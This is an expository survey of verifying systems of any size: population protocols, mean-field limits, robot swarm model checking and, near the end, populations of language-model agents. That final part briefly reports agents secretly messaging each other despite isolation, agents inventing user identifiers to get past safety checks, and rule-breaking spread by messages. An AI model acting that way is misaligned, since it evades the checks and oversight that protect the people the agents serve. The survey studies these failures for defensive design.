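Peregrine's developers set out to remove two drawbacks of its first version. It produced no proof that others could check, so users had to trust its verdict. It also failed on protocols that never come to rest, including some that need few states. In one example, the agents must decide whether blue agents outnumber red ones by at least 2^k. Each agent starts with one pebble. When a red and a blue agent with exactly one pebble each meet, both discard their pebbles. To save states, an agent may hold only zero pebbles or a power of two. Blue agents keep merging and splitting their pebbles at random. If their lead is large enough, one of them eventually holds 2^k pebbles and all agents then settle on "yes", but the pebbles keep moving forever.

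Peregrine 2.0, released in 2020, looks for a *stage graph*, a sequence of milestones that may branch. Each stage is a set of configurations that no meeting can leave. It also has a number, computed from the configuration, that some possible series of meetings always reduces until the crowd reaches a later stage. For the majority protocol with a red majority, there are three stages:

1. There are more active reds than active greens. The number of active agents can always fall through rule 1 until no active green is left.
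2. There is an active red agent and no active green one. The number of passive greens can always fall through rule 2.
3. No agent is green.

In stage 2, rule 4 can also raise the number of passive greens. The proof still holds because random meetings will eventually include a series that brings the number to zero. With a fixed number of agents, there are only finitely many configurations, so the chance of such a series cannot shrink towards zero.

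Esparza, Blondin and colleagues proved that every correct protocol has a stage graph whose stages and numbers can be written in Presburger arithmetic. A program can check any proposed graph of this kind. The theorem also gives a new proof that these protocols compute only Presburger predicates, because the first stage separates the starting configurations whose answer is "yes" from all others.

To find the stages, Peregrine 2.0 looks for rules that eventually become permanently unusable, such as rule 1 in the majority protocol. It finished the majority protocol in a couple of seconds and also verified approximate majority, flock-of-birds, threshold and remainder protocols. The linear constraints become too large for protocols beyond some dozens of states and some thousands of rules. Some fast protocols are far larger, and Esparza mentions one for majority with tens of thousands of states.

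A stage graph of this kind does not limit how long the agents may take. For example, the protocol that needs more than 10¹⁸ meetings for 21 agents has a short, valid stage graph.

### Very large crowds as equations

For speed and typical behaviour, researchers often replace the crowd by differential equations, called its *mean-field* or *fluid* limit. Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat, in *A Simple Population Protocol for Fast Robust Approximate Majority*, studied a vote that has three states, x, y and blank. In each meeting, one agent is the sender and the other the receiver, and only the receiver can change:

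- if the sender has an opinion and the receiver is blank, the receiver adopts that opinion;
- if the two have opposite opinions, the receiver becomes blank.

Let x, y and b also stand for the fractions of agents in each state, so that x + y + b = 1. The number of agents with opinion x grows by one if the sender is in x and the receiver is blank, which in a large crowd has probability xb. It falls by one if the sender is in y and the receiver in x, which has probability xy. Each change alters the fraction by 1/N, where N is the number of agents. If N meetings make up one unit of time, then

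dx/dt = xb − xy and dy/dt = yb − xy.

The same two equations describe a thousand agents and a billion. A theorem by Thomas Kurtz justifies this for systems in which each event involves a fixed number of agents, the rates depend smoothly enough on the fractions, and the starting fractions approach a limit as N grows. Under these conditions, for every finite time T and every error ε > 0, the probability that the real fractions ever differ from the solution by more than ε before time T tends to zero as N grows (Bortolussi and Hillston, *Fluid Model Checking*, 2012). *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) adds that the random fluctuations around the solution are of order 1/√N, which is about one percent for ten thousand agents and about a tenth of a percent for a million.

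### Where the limit misleads

Suppose the vote starts evenly split, with x = y = ½ and no blanks. By symmetry x and y stay equal, so b = 1 − 2x, and the first equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − 3x).

The right-hand side is negative while x is above ⅓ and zero at ⅓. The solution therefore goes to a state where one third of the agents hold each opinion and one third are blank, and it stays there.

A real crowd does not stay there. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

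d(x − y)/dt = b(x − y).

An exact tie remains a tie, but any difference grows, at first by a factor of e about every three units of time. In a finite crowd, random meetings soon create a difference of order 1/√N. This grows to a large majority in roughly 3 ln √N units of time, which is about 14 units, or 140,000 meetings, for ten thousand agents. One opinion then takes over completely. Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat proved that, with high probability, the crowd agrees within on the order of N log N meetings if at least one agent starts with an opinion.

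*Undecided State Dynamics with Many Opinions* (Cooper, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any number of opinions and any starting configuration. Ignoring logarithmic factors, n agents with k opinions need at most about kn or n^(3/2) meetings, whichever is smaller.

Kurtz's theorem still holds because it fixes the time T before letting N grow. The tie breaks at a time that grows with ln N, so for any fixed T, a large enough population is still nearly tied at T. But for every particular N, the prediction that the tie lasts forever is wrong.

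The equations can also be wrong about close votes, because they predict that the opinion with more supporters at the start always wins. In a finite crowd, random fluctuations can erase a small lead. *An Almost Tight Lower Bound for Plurality Consensus with Undecided State Dynamics* (2025) gives the usual requirement for approximate majority as a lead of order √(n log n). Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 21 votes among a hundred agents and 3,700 among a million. Protocols for exact majority are correct even when the lead is one vote, but with a fixed number of states they are generally slow.

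The equations and the proof conflict even more sharply for the four-state protocol. Suppose 60 percent of the agents start red. Active reds and greens cancel until the active greens are gone and 20 percent of all agents are active red. From then on, passive greens turn red when they meet active reds, and passive reds turn green when they meet passive greens. These effects balance when there are as many passive reds as active reds, which leaves 60 percent of the agents answering green. The equations predict that this wrong majority lasts forever, but the proof for every N shows that all agents end up red. With a hundred agents, this does happen, but only after more than 10²¹ meetings on average. Over any realistic time, the equations better describe what an observer would see.

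Long-run predictions need extra assumptions. *Mean-field analysis of load balancing principles in large scale systems* (2023) requires, among other things, that the random system has a unique long-run distribution for each N. The three-state vote does not meet this condition, because it can end with everyone in x or everyone in y. Bournez, Chassaing and colleagues (2009), in *On the Convergence of Population Protocols When Population Goes to Infinity*, concluded from another example that population protocols seem to have rather different computational power when the population is huge.

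### One agent in a large crowd

Even when the fractions are nearly predictable, each agent's own path remains random. Bortolussi and Hillston use the equations to check properties of one agent, for example "with probability at least 0.9, a client that sends a request gets a reply within ten seconds". Their *fluid model checking* has three steps:

1. Solve the equations for the whole crowd.
2. Build a model of a single agent whose chance of moving at each moment depends on the crowd only through this solution.
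3. Check the property on the single-agent model.

In the example, clients request data, wait, and then either process the reply or recover from a timeout, while servers handle the requests. The model of a single client has four states, however many clients and servers there are. A client's chance of getting a server depends on the fraction of servers free at that moment, which the equations give.

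The method relies on a consequence of Kurtz's theorem. If we follow a fixed number of agents up to a fixed time, the probability that the simplified model ever differs from their real behaviour tends to zero as the total number of agents grows. The agents we follow also become independent of one another.

In the client-server example, with two clients for each server, the approximation was already quite precise at 15 agents in total, but this is one system with one set of parameters. Error bounds exist, though Bortolussi and Hillston call them very loose.

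A small error in a probability can also reverse a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a property requires a probability of at most 0.9, and the probability is exactly 0.9 in the limit but slightly higher for every finite crowd. The property then holds in the limit but fails for every finite crowd. Bortolussi and Hillston exclude such borderline cases by requiring the property to be *robust*, meaning that slightly different thresholds would not change the verdict. They showed that almost all thresholds satisfy this. For a robust property, there is a number N₀ such that the verdict for the limit is correct for every crowd of at least N₀ agents.

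Unlike a cutoff theorem, this result does not specify how many agents are enough, so an engineer with 500 agents does not know whether it applies. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi, 2017) extended the method from properties of single agents to the number of agents that satisfy a property, using approximations that include random fluctuations.

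The basic method also covers only properties with a time limit. In the tied three-state vote, the single-agent model describes an agent that keeps losing its opinion and adopting a new one, favoring neither opinion. This is accurate over any fixed period if the crowd is large enough. But in the model the agent goes on changing its mind forever, while in every real crowd the changes stop once everyone agrees.

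## Can the knowledge and behaviour of robot swarms be verified at any size?

A robot swarm is a group of identical robots that follow simple local rules. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London note in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* that engineers usually study swarms by simulation, which covers one size at a time, or with differential equations, which assume infinitely many robots. From 2013 on, they developed methods that prove properties of a swarm for every number of robots, including properties about what each robot knows.

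### What an agent knows

The models are *interpreted systems*, a standard way to describe groups of agents. Each agent has local states, a protocol that lists the actions it may take in each state, and a rule that determines its next state. The environment is a special agent with its own state. An agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every reachable global state in which the agent has the same local state as it does now.

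Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, use the example of trains that share a tunnel with room for one. A train is waiting, in the tunnel or away, and the environment is a traffic light. A train can enter only on green, which turns the light red, and its exit turns the light green again. With K_i for "agent i knows that", one specification is

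∀i ≠ j. A G (tunnel_i → K_i ¬tunnel_j).

In every reachable state where train i is in the tunnel, all the other trains are outside, so train i knows that they are outside. A waiting train does not know whether the tunnel is free, because its local state is the same either way. Knowledge in this sense depends only on which states the system can reach and requires no reasoning by the train.

This formula is equivalent to mutual exclusion, meaning that two trains are never in the tunnel together. An agent can only know what is true, so the formula implies mutual exclusion, and the argument above gives the converse. An agent also always knows its own local state. One of Kouvaros's examples requires that a robot knows it is in the goal region when it halts. Since the robot's position is part of its local state in that model, the formula only requires that robots never halt outside the goal region.

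Knowledge adds more when agents learn from one another. In the muddy children puzzle, each child sees which of the others have muddy foreheads but cannot see its own. Regular model checking can represent the children as a word, such as mmc for three children of whom the first two are muddy. A child cannot tell apart two words that differ only in its own letter.

1. The father announces that somebody is muddy, which rules out ccc.
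2. No child can say yet whether it is muddy. This rules out mcc, cmc and ccm, because a single muddy child would have seen no mud and known.
3. The first child had considered mmc and cmc possible. Only mmc is left, so it knows that it is muddy.

The puzzle takes more rounds when more children are muddy, so a specification for any number of children has to allow repeated announcements. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* shows that verification is decidable without such repetition and undecidable with it. The paper's program tries to learn a finite automaton that describes the order in which announcements rule out words. It succeeds whenever such an automaton exists, and it verified the puzzle for any number of children.

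### When extra agents make no difference

The agents in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's models affect one another through shared actions. Kouvaros (2015), in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes five kinds of action, where agents have the same role if they run the same template:

- *asynchronous*: one agent moves by itself;
- *agent-environment*: one agent and the environment move together;
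- *role-synchronous*: all agents of one role move together with the environment;
- *global-synchronous*: all agents and the environment move together;
- *multi-role*: agents of different roles move together.

If agents have only asynchronous, role-synchronous and global-synchronous actions, the cutoff is the number of agents that the formula mentions, with at least one for each role. The copycat argument works here because extra agents can repeat the private moves of one agent in their role, so they are ready for a joint action whenever that agent is. Conversely, we can remove extra agents from a run because their private moves affect no other agent.

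The copying argument fails for agent-environment actions because a second train cannot follow the first into the tunnel. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore compare the agent template with the environment template.

1. Pair the agent's initial state with the environment's initial state.
2. For each pair, find every shared action that the agent could take next, possibly after some private moves.
3. The environment must allow each of these actions in its paired state. Pair the two states that result, and repeat from step 2 until no new pairs appear.

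The trains pass this test. A train is paired with red when it is in the tunnel and with green when it is waiting or away. The environment can therefore turn to another train only after returning to green. For the controller, any other train's passage is a complete loop, so two trains are enough to check a formula about two trains. The proof assumes that the environment allows each shared action in only one of its states.

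Some systems fail the test and have no cutoff. In one example by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, each visit to a certain state uses up another agent, as in the rendezvous template without a cutoff. The test fails at the initial pair, where the agent is ready for an action that the environment does not yet allow.

Kouvaros proved all the procedures in the next table *sound*, meaning that every answer they give is correct. The *complete* ones also give an answer for every input.

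| System | Cutoff | Simulation test | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents act at every step | found by a search with a known limit | not needed | yes |
| Asynchronous, role-synchronous and global-synchronous actions | agents in the formula | not needed | yes |
| Asynchronous, agent-environment and global-synchronous actions | agents in the formula | needed | no |
| Asynchronous, agent-environment and multi-role actions | agents in the formula, plus a number that depends on the template | needed | no |
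| Other systems with one action at a time | found by a search that may never end | a more general one | no |

Kouvaros's tool, MCMAS-P, implements the procedures for all but the first row. It reads the templates and the formula, selects a procedure, and uses MCMAS, an ordinary model checker for multi-agent systems, to check the instances up to the cutoff.

| Example | Cutoff | States | Total time |
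|---|---|---|---|
| Trains of two kinds | 2 of each | 64 | under 1 s |
| Robots foraging for food | 2 and 3 | 648 | under 1 s |
| Alpha algorithm for swarms | 3 | 177,243 | 532 s |
| MSI, MESI and MOESI cache protocols | not needed | 108 to 216 | 1 to 6 s |

For the cache protocols, the specification required a modified cache to know that the others are invalid. This held in an abstract model that covers systems of every size, so the tool did not need to look for a cutoff. The foraging specification requires a robot to know a certain fact about an agent in the other role whenever that fact is true.

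Without a cutoff, MCMAS took 3 seconds for 20 trains, 128 seconds for 40 and about 22 minutes for 60. It did not finish within an hour for 80.

### The alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot is *connected* if enough robots are within range. It is always in one of two modes, forward or coherence, and follows four rules:

- forward and connected: keep going;
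- forward and not connected: turn round and switch to coherence;
- coherence and not connected: keep going;
- coherence and connected: turn left or right at random and switch to forward.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, modelled the robots on a grid of five by five squares whose opposite edges join. Robots have a range of one square and a connection threshold of two. They all start in the same square and choose any of four directions. The specification is that each robot knows it will be connected again and again, forever:

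∀i. K_i G F connected_i.

Much like environment abstraction, the abstract model keeps the agents named in the formula exact and records only which local states the others occupy. The specification was false in this model, but that could have been a false alarm. The tool then looked for a number c such that c real robots can do everything the abstract model allows and additional robots can never block a joint action. It found c = 3 after about nine minutes. Checking three robots took another 15 seconds and showed that the specification is false for them, and therefore for every larger swarm.

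Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe a run in which two robots start east and one starts west. The grid's columns are numbered 0 to 4, and column 4 is next to column 0.

| Step | The pair's column | Third robot's column | Third robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | connected, heads west |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | loses contact, turns east |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | not connected, keeps going |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | not connected, keeps going |
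| 4 | 4 | 2 | not connected, keeps going |

The third robot follows the pair forever, two squares behind. A larger swarm fails in the same way if one robot starts west and all the others start east.

The specification is true for two robots because they always lose contact at the same moment, both turn round, and return on the next step to where they were in contact. These results make sense only if a robot counts itself towards the threshold of two, since otherwise a pair could never be connected.

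Clare Dixon and colleagues had already found the failure in a swarm of three robots in 2012. The proof shows that a larger swarm would not do better. Ordinary model checking could not have shown this, because it took 197 seconds for five robots and ran out of time for seven.

### How many faulty robots the swarm can bear

Kouvaros and Lomuscio added faults to the same algorithm in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*. A faulty robot may get stuck in one direction or choose the wrong one, misjudge whether it is connected, or fail to update its mode. It may also behave correctly for a while.

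The extended tool, MCMAS-PFI, builds the proportion of faulty robots into the model. Checking every mixture of correct and faulty robots would not show whether the specification holds at a given proportion, because it might fail only when most robots are faulty. Before the run starts, the environment assigns roles in a fixed cycle, for example three correct robots and then one faulty one. Every instance then has the chosen proportion, and the existing procedures apply.

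The connection property applies only to the correct robots. With one robot in four faulty, it remained true throughout, and the weaker fault-tolerance specifications, such as the swarm recovering after a fault, were also true. With one in three faulty, all of these properties failed. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the algorithm tolerates any share of faulty robots below 33 percent. But the tool tests only proportions of the form one in λ, so neither result covers a share such as three in ten.

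The limit resembles the condition n > 3t for Byzantine agreement, but it comes from checking one algorithm on one grid. These faults are also milder than Byzantine faults. The robots signal to one another only by being within range, so a faulty robot cannot send false messages.

In the earlier study, the same property failed for three or more robots even without faults. The study of faults has a different starting condition, in which at least one robot starts in each possible direction. This excludes the run with one robot heading west and all the others east. The tolerance of one in four therefore depends on how the robots start.

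### Choosing the better of two sites

In an opinion-formation protocol, a swarm has to agree on one option, such as a site to explore. Each robot repeatedly adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. Robots spend more time promoting a better site, which is supposed to tip the decision towards it.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model of these protocols records what fraction of the swarm is in each local state, rounded to a finite set of values. It leaves out positions and treats a robot's neighbours as a random sample. If the swarm is much larger than a neighbourhood, the probability of adopting an opinion depends almost entirely on the fractions. With two sites, A and B, and 25 neighbours, a robot adopts A if at least 13 of them favour it. If a is the fraction of active robots that favour A, the probability is

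P(a) = Σ C(25, r) · aʳ · (1 − a)²⁵⁻ʳ, for r from 13 to 25.

The model then moves exactly this fraction of the active robots to A, up to rounding, so it ignores chance fluctuations around the average. Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that a swarm with sites of quality 8 and 4 always reaches a lasting consensus on the better site, and that this is common knowledge in the swarm. The tool checked ten such specifications in about five seconds, and all were true.

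The claim about the better site is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions, which allow any starting mixture, including one where all robots favour the worse site. In that case no robot ever meets a supporter of the better site, so the swarm can never choose it. Even if 40 percent of robots favour the better site at the start, the formula gives about 15 percent after one step and almost none after two. All robots are still active at that point, so the extra promotion time has had no effect. Either the tool's input allowed fewer starting mixtures than the paper describes, or the reported result is wrong.

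### Robots that come and go, or act at random

In all these models, the number of robots is arbitrary but stays the same during a run, whereas real robots can break down or arrive late. Kouvaros points out that if a train disappears while it is in the tunnel, the light stays red and no train can ever enter again. A proof for every fixed number of trains does not rule out this failure.

In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) study systems that agents can join or leave at any moment, with finitely many participants in each run. The verification problem for these systems is undecidable in general. The proof uses agents as the memory of a counter machine whose counters may spontaneously decrease, which happens whenever an agent leaves. They found one decidable class and, for another class, a procedure that does not always give an answer.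 Their tool, MCMAS-OP, implements procedures for both classes, and they tested it on two examples.

Many swarm protocols also use random choices. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano model both these choices and an arbitrary order of moves. A *scheduler* decides which action comes next, and chance decides its result. A specification can then require the probability of an event to stay within a limit under every scheduler.

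The general problem is again undecidable, and Lomuscio and Pirovano know of no cutoff results for systems with probabilities. Instead, they use a form of counter abstraction. If the probability of failure in the abstract model is at most 5 percent under every scheduler, the same limit applies to swarms of every size. If it is 20 percent, the swarms may still meet the 5 percent limit, because runs that the abstraction adds may account for the excess. Their tool, which extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM, has been used on robots that move along a track, foraging robots and the jamming of a communication channel.

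Unlike the mean-field methods for large crowds, this approach gives a limit for small swarms too. The number of robots still has to stay the same during a run.

### From the model to the robots

The proofs cover any number of robots, but only in the arena the model describes. The template for the alpha algorithm includes the robot's position, so a larger grid requires a different template and a new proof. The proof also applies to a thousand robots on the same 25 squares, where that many real robots would not fit. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their model has no collision avoidance.

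The model also simplifies motion and sensing. Robots move one whole square at a time in one of four directions, and all of them finish each phase before the next begins. Kouvaros and Lomuscio justify this by noting that the robots have the same speed and update their connections frequently. The environment counts the robots within range and correctly signals to each one whether it is connected. Errors occur only in the study of faults, and only in robots designated as faulty.

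A proof that a swarm behaves correctly applies to real robots only if the model includes everything they can do. Radio noise could make correct robots lose contact in ways the model excludes, so the result about one faulty robot in four guarantees nothing about a physical swarm with that share of faults.

A failure in the model may not occur in practice either. The third robot stays two squares behind the pair only because all the robots move at the same speed. If it were one percent faster, it would come within range after about a hundred steps. If it were one percent slower, the pair would eventually catch up with it on the joined grid, but in an open field it would keep falling behind. Engineers can use the run as a test case for simulations or real robots with realistic speeds.

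All of these tools need a finite template, but real robots measure continuous distances and speeds. In 2015 Kouvaros suggested handling unbounded data by first reducing each agent to finitely many states, then applying the methods for any number of agents. A robot with a neural-network controller would need the same first step, and the proof would apply to the real controller only if the finite template allowed everything the network might do.

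## Do the assumptions hold for populations of AI agents?

Agents built on language models, like robots with neural-network controllers, are hard to describe with a finite template. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *language-model agent* runs such a model in a loop. When the model's output calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file system, the surrounding program adds the tool's reply to the text and runs the model again.

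The theorems assume identical agents with finitely many states and a fixed way of communicating. Agreement proofs also assume that at most t agents are faulty. The AI agents that developers built in 2026 fit none of these assumptions well, and they fit some much worse than others.

### Copies with different instructions

Thousands of agents can run the same model with the same weights, the numbers that training produces. They usually differ in their tools, their stored notes and their prompts, the instructions they start with. The theory can often accommodate different prompts. If there is a fixed list of roles, such as planner, programmer and reviewer, each role can be a separate template, and many of the results allow several templates. Even if every agent has its own prompt, one template can cover them all if it starts by picking any possible prompt. The proof then has to hold for every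 mixture of prompts, including unrealistic ones, so it may fail even if the property could be proved for the mixture actually in use.

Names cause more trouble because the decidability results for crowds rely on agents being anonymous, and developers often name agents so that others can address them. A crowd whose agents have identities can be Turing-complete.

Training changes the template. When a developer installs a new version of the model, results that depended on the old version's behaviour no longer apply. An agent that adjusted its own weights as it worked would change its template mid-run.

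### Finite, but far too large

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context. If an agent keeps nothing outside its context, the context is its local state, so the agent is a finite automaton. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, it has 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 states, and real contexts are often much longer. For crowds with disjunctive guards, the cutoff |Q| + 2 would require checking instances of up to about 10^5,000 agents, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

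Many agents also keep files or a database that can grow without limit. An agent that can reread and rewrite such a store is in principle a Turing machine, so even questions about a single agent become undecidable. In a population, much weaker memory is enough to cause undecidability, because two agents with one private counter each can carry out any computation if the population can broadcast or use a lock.

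For narrow tasks, though, a small template can describe a language model well. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted one from each of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if the words match. An agent remembers up to its last five meetings, and each meeting has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they recorded the probability that the model picks each word. They then simulated large populations from these probabilities alone, and the results agreed closely with runs that queried the models directly.

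### Channels that nobody planned

A proof that assumes agents communicate through one channel can fail if they find another. Similarly, verification of one-way rings becomes undecidable when the token can carry data. Language-model agents can leave text for one another in any resource they share, such as a file name or a code comment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, so a proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to them.

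Some agents can also start and stop other agents, so the number of agents can change during a run, as in the open systems that Kouvaros and colleagues studied.

### Copies that fail together

Designers of threshold algorithms usually justify the limit t by assuming that agents fail independently. Suppose a hundred agents run an algorithm that tolerates 33 faults, and each agent gets 5 percent of inputs wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that more than 33 agents fail on the same input is about 10⁻¹⁹. If the agents are copies that respond alike to the same input, all hundred fail together on 5 percent of inputs, and adding more copies would not lower that rate.

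Real copies lie somewhere in between, because their prompts and random choices differ. Mixing models from different companies may not reduce the problem much, because measurements show that different models also make the same mistakes.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Every model was wrong on 160 of them, which could just mean that those questions were hard or the answer key was wrong. But the models also tended to choose the same wrong answers. If they had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six other questions.

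*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a mixed population may become less diverse as its models improve.

This makes voting among models less reliable. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. All three studies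 used fixed questions, so they do not measure how often agents fail together while running a protocol.

Agents can also pass faults on. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) studied teams of four in which the last agent could check a prerequisite and then act, act directly, or do nothing. Zhu fixed the work of the other three agents and varied only the message that reached the last one. The last agent broke the rules in 21.4 percent of cases when it got the real message, in 5.0 percent when it got a neutral message in the same format, and in 1.0 percent when it got none. On other tasks, where only the message contained the information needed to act safely, delivering it raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. These results show that the number of faulty agents can depend on what the agents tell one another, but they don't show how often deployed agents fail, because Zhu constructed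 the tasks for the experiment.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list both problems among six ways such systems can fail. They call one *monoculture collapse*, in which similar models fail on the same inputs, and the other *conformity bias*, in which agents tend to reinforce one another's errors.

### Certifying the interface

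An engineer can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the language model out of the proof. An agent acts on the outside world through an *interface*, a set of calls that ordinary software accepts or rejects. The engineer can verify this software together with the most permissive agent possible:

1. List the states that the interface distinguishes for each agent, such as "no lock", "waiting" and "holding the lock".
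2. Use a template that can make any call at any time, with any content, or do nothing.
3. Let the interface accept or reject each call according to its rules.
4. Prove the property for any number of copies of this template.

The proof is sound because the template can do whatever a real agent does, so the model includes every real run. The compositional proofs for cache protocols used the same idea, replacing all but a few nodes with one that could send almost any message.

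This template may have three states instead of 10^5,000. It also covers agents with different models, prompts and memories, agents whose weights have changed, and agents controlled by an attacker, so the engineer no longer has to assume that the agents are identical or simple.

Suppose a server grants a lock only when the lock is free, and accepts changes to a shared file only from the agent that holds the lock. As in the earlier single-lock example, the number of free locks plus the number of holders is always one, so two agents can never change the file at the same time, no matter how many agents there are or what they request. Similarly, if the payment server checks for the required permission, one can prove that no agent makes a payment without it.

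Quorums also work if a server accepts one vote per agent and approves a proposal when more than half of the n agents have voted for it. Two conflicting proposals would need more than n votes in total, so the server can never approve both. This proof doesn't require a limit on the number of faulty agents, because the server stops anyone from voting twice. If the agents send their votes directly to one another, a faulty agent can tell each recipient something different, and safety again depends on a condition such as n > 3t.

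The proof does not show that an approved proposal is right. If a hundred copies of an agent share a misconception, they can approve it unanimously without breaking any rule. The proof also does not rule out harmful emails if the interface permits them along with harmless ones. Software can check who sent an email and whether they had permission, but whether its content is true or harmful depends on facts that the interface does not record.

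Liveness also cannot be proved without further assumptions, because the permissive template allows an agent to do nothing. An agent could keep the lock forever. The server controls the lock, so it can prevent this with a time limit, but it cannot make an agent finish its task.

The proof assumes that agents can act only through the interface. If they know an administrator's password or can reach the file by another route, the template omits some of their possible actions and the proof does not apply.

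### What verification work on these agents covers

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only two verify systems with several agents, and both reduce the system to a single automaton. One checks how a group of robots divides its tasks. The other, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite automaton, much like the permissive template.

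The survey discusses how the resources needed for verification grow with the number of agents, but not how to prove a system correct for any number of them. Its ten open problems include interactions between agents, such as collusion and cascading failures, but not correctness at every size.

Dantas and colleagues also report two obstacles that would remain even with a perfect method for verifying any number of agents. First, someone has to write a formal specification. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the formal planning problems that language models produced from ordinary language had the intended meaning. Second, blocking forbidden actions can keep agents from doing their work. In one study of two models on customer-service tasks, a checker intercepted up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Agents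 often made up user identifiers to get past the checks. Dantas and colleagues give this study's result their lowest rating for certainty.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, verified software that coordinates agents with a shared memory. In one example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a booking request. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the wrong day, although every component worked as designed.

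Khan formally described four such faults and used a model checker to find an example of each with two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. For the remedies, Khan used Verus, a tool that proves properties of code by logical deduction instead of searching configurations. Such proofs can in principle cover any number of agents. But the paper's model has a finite set of agents, and its listed contributions do not include a result for every number of agents.

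The remedies for outdated reads follow familiar database methods. An agent can lock the data while it works. Compared with running without protection, this cost up to 1.6 times as much on GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Or the system can check before saving that nothing the agent read has changed, which used about 8 percent more tokens on one workload. Khan's results assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which deployed models usually do not. Proofs with the permissive template don't need this assumption.

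Some systems skip advance proofs. The software in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks each message against fixed rules while agents negotiate. These checks can stop a forbidden message however many agents there are, but they do not show what could happen over a whole run.

### How group size changes behaviour

Interface proofs do not cover what a group of agents will agree on or how it will treat people. Developers rely on tests for these questions, usually with far fewer agents than they may later deploy.

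In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the word-matching game with ten possible words. No agent could see the whole group, and the instructions did not mention a group. Every group still settled on a single word, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

Groups settled on some words much more often than others, even with models that had no preference when tested alone. In a version with only two words, Q and M, a single Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8 percent of first moves, statistically indistinguishable from chance. After a failed match, it almost always switched to its partner's word. By the third meeting, it responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped, and it chose M about 56 percent of the time. Further meetings strengthened this preference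 until the group agreed on M. Testing one agent with an empty memory could not have revealed the preference.

Flint and colleagues then varied the size of the group. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 62.6 to 72.0, 98.1 and 100 percent as the group grew. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word, as the equations for an infinitely large group predict. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

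Tests on small groups can even give the wrong direction for a larger group's preference. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between the words "straight" and "gay", a single agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A test with up to five agents would have missed this reversal. For a few word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to reach agreement, although smaller ones did.

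Methods that prove a state reachable or unreachable add little here. The models in this game give each word some probability, however small, so either word can win in a population of any size. The probability of each outcome changes with n, and analyzing that change requires probabilistic methods.

Group size matters in another way when agents can see the whole group's opinions. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) repeatedly showed one agent at a time all the others' opinions on an arbitrary choice and asked for its own. A group of 25 Llama 3 agents soon agreed, but a group of 150 split into ever smaller factions. Agents followed the majority less as groups grew, and agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000.

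Strong conformity brings its own danger. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opposing opinions. Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

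P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own preference. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

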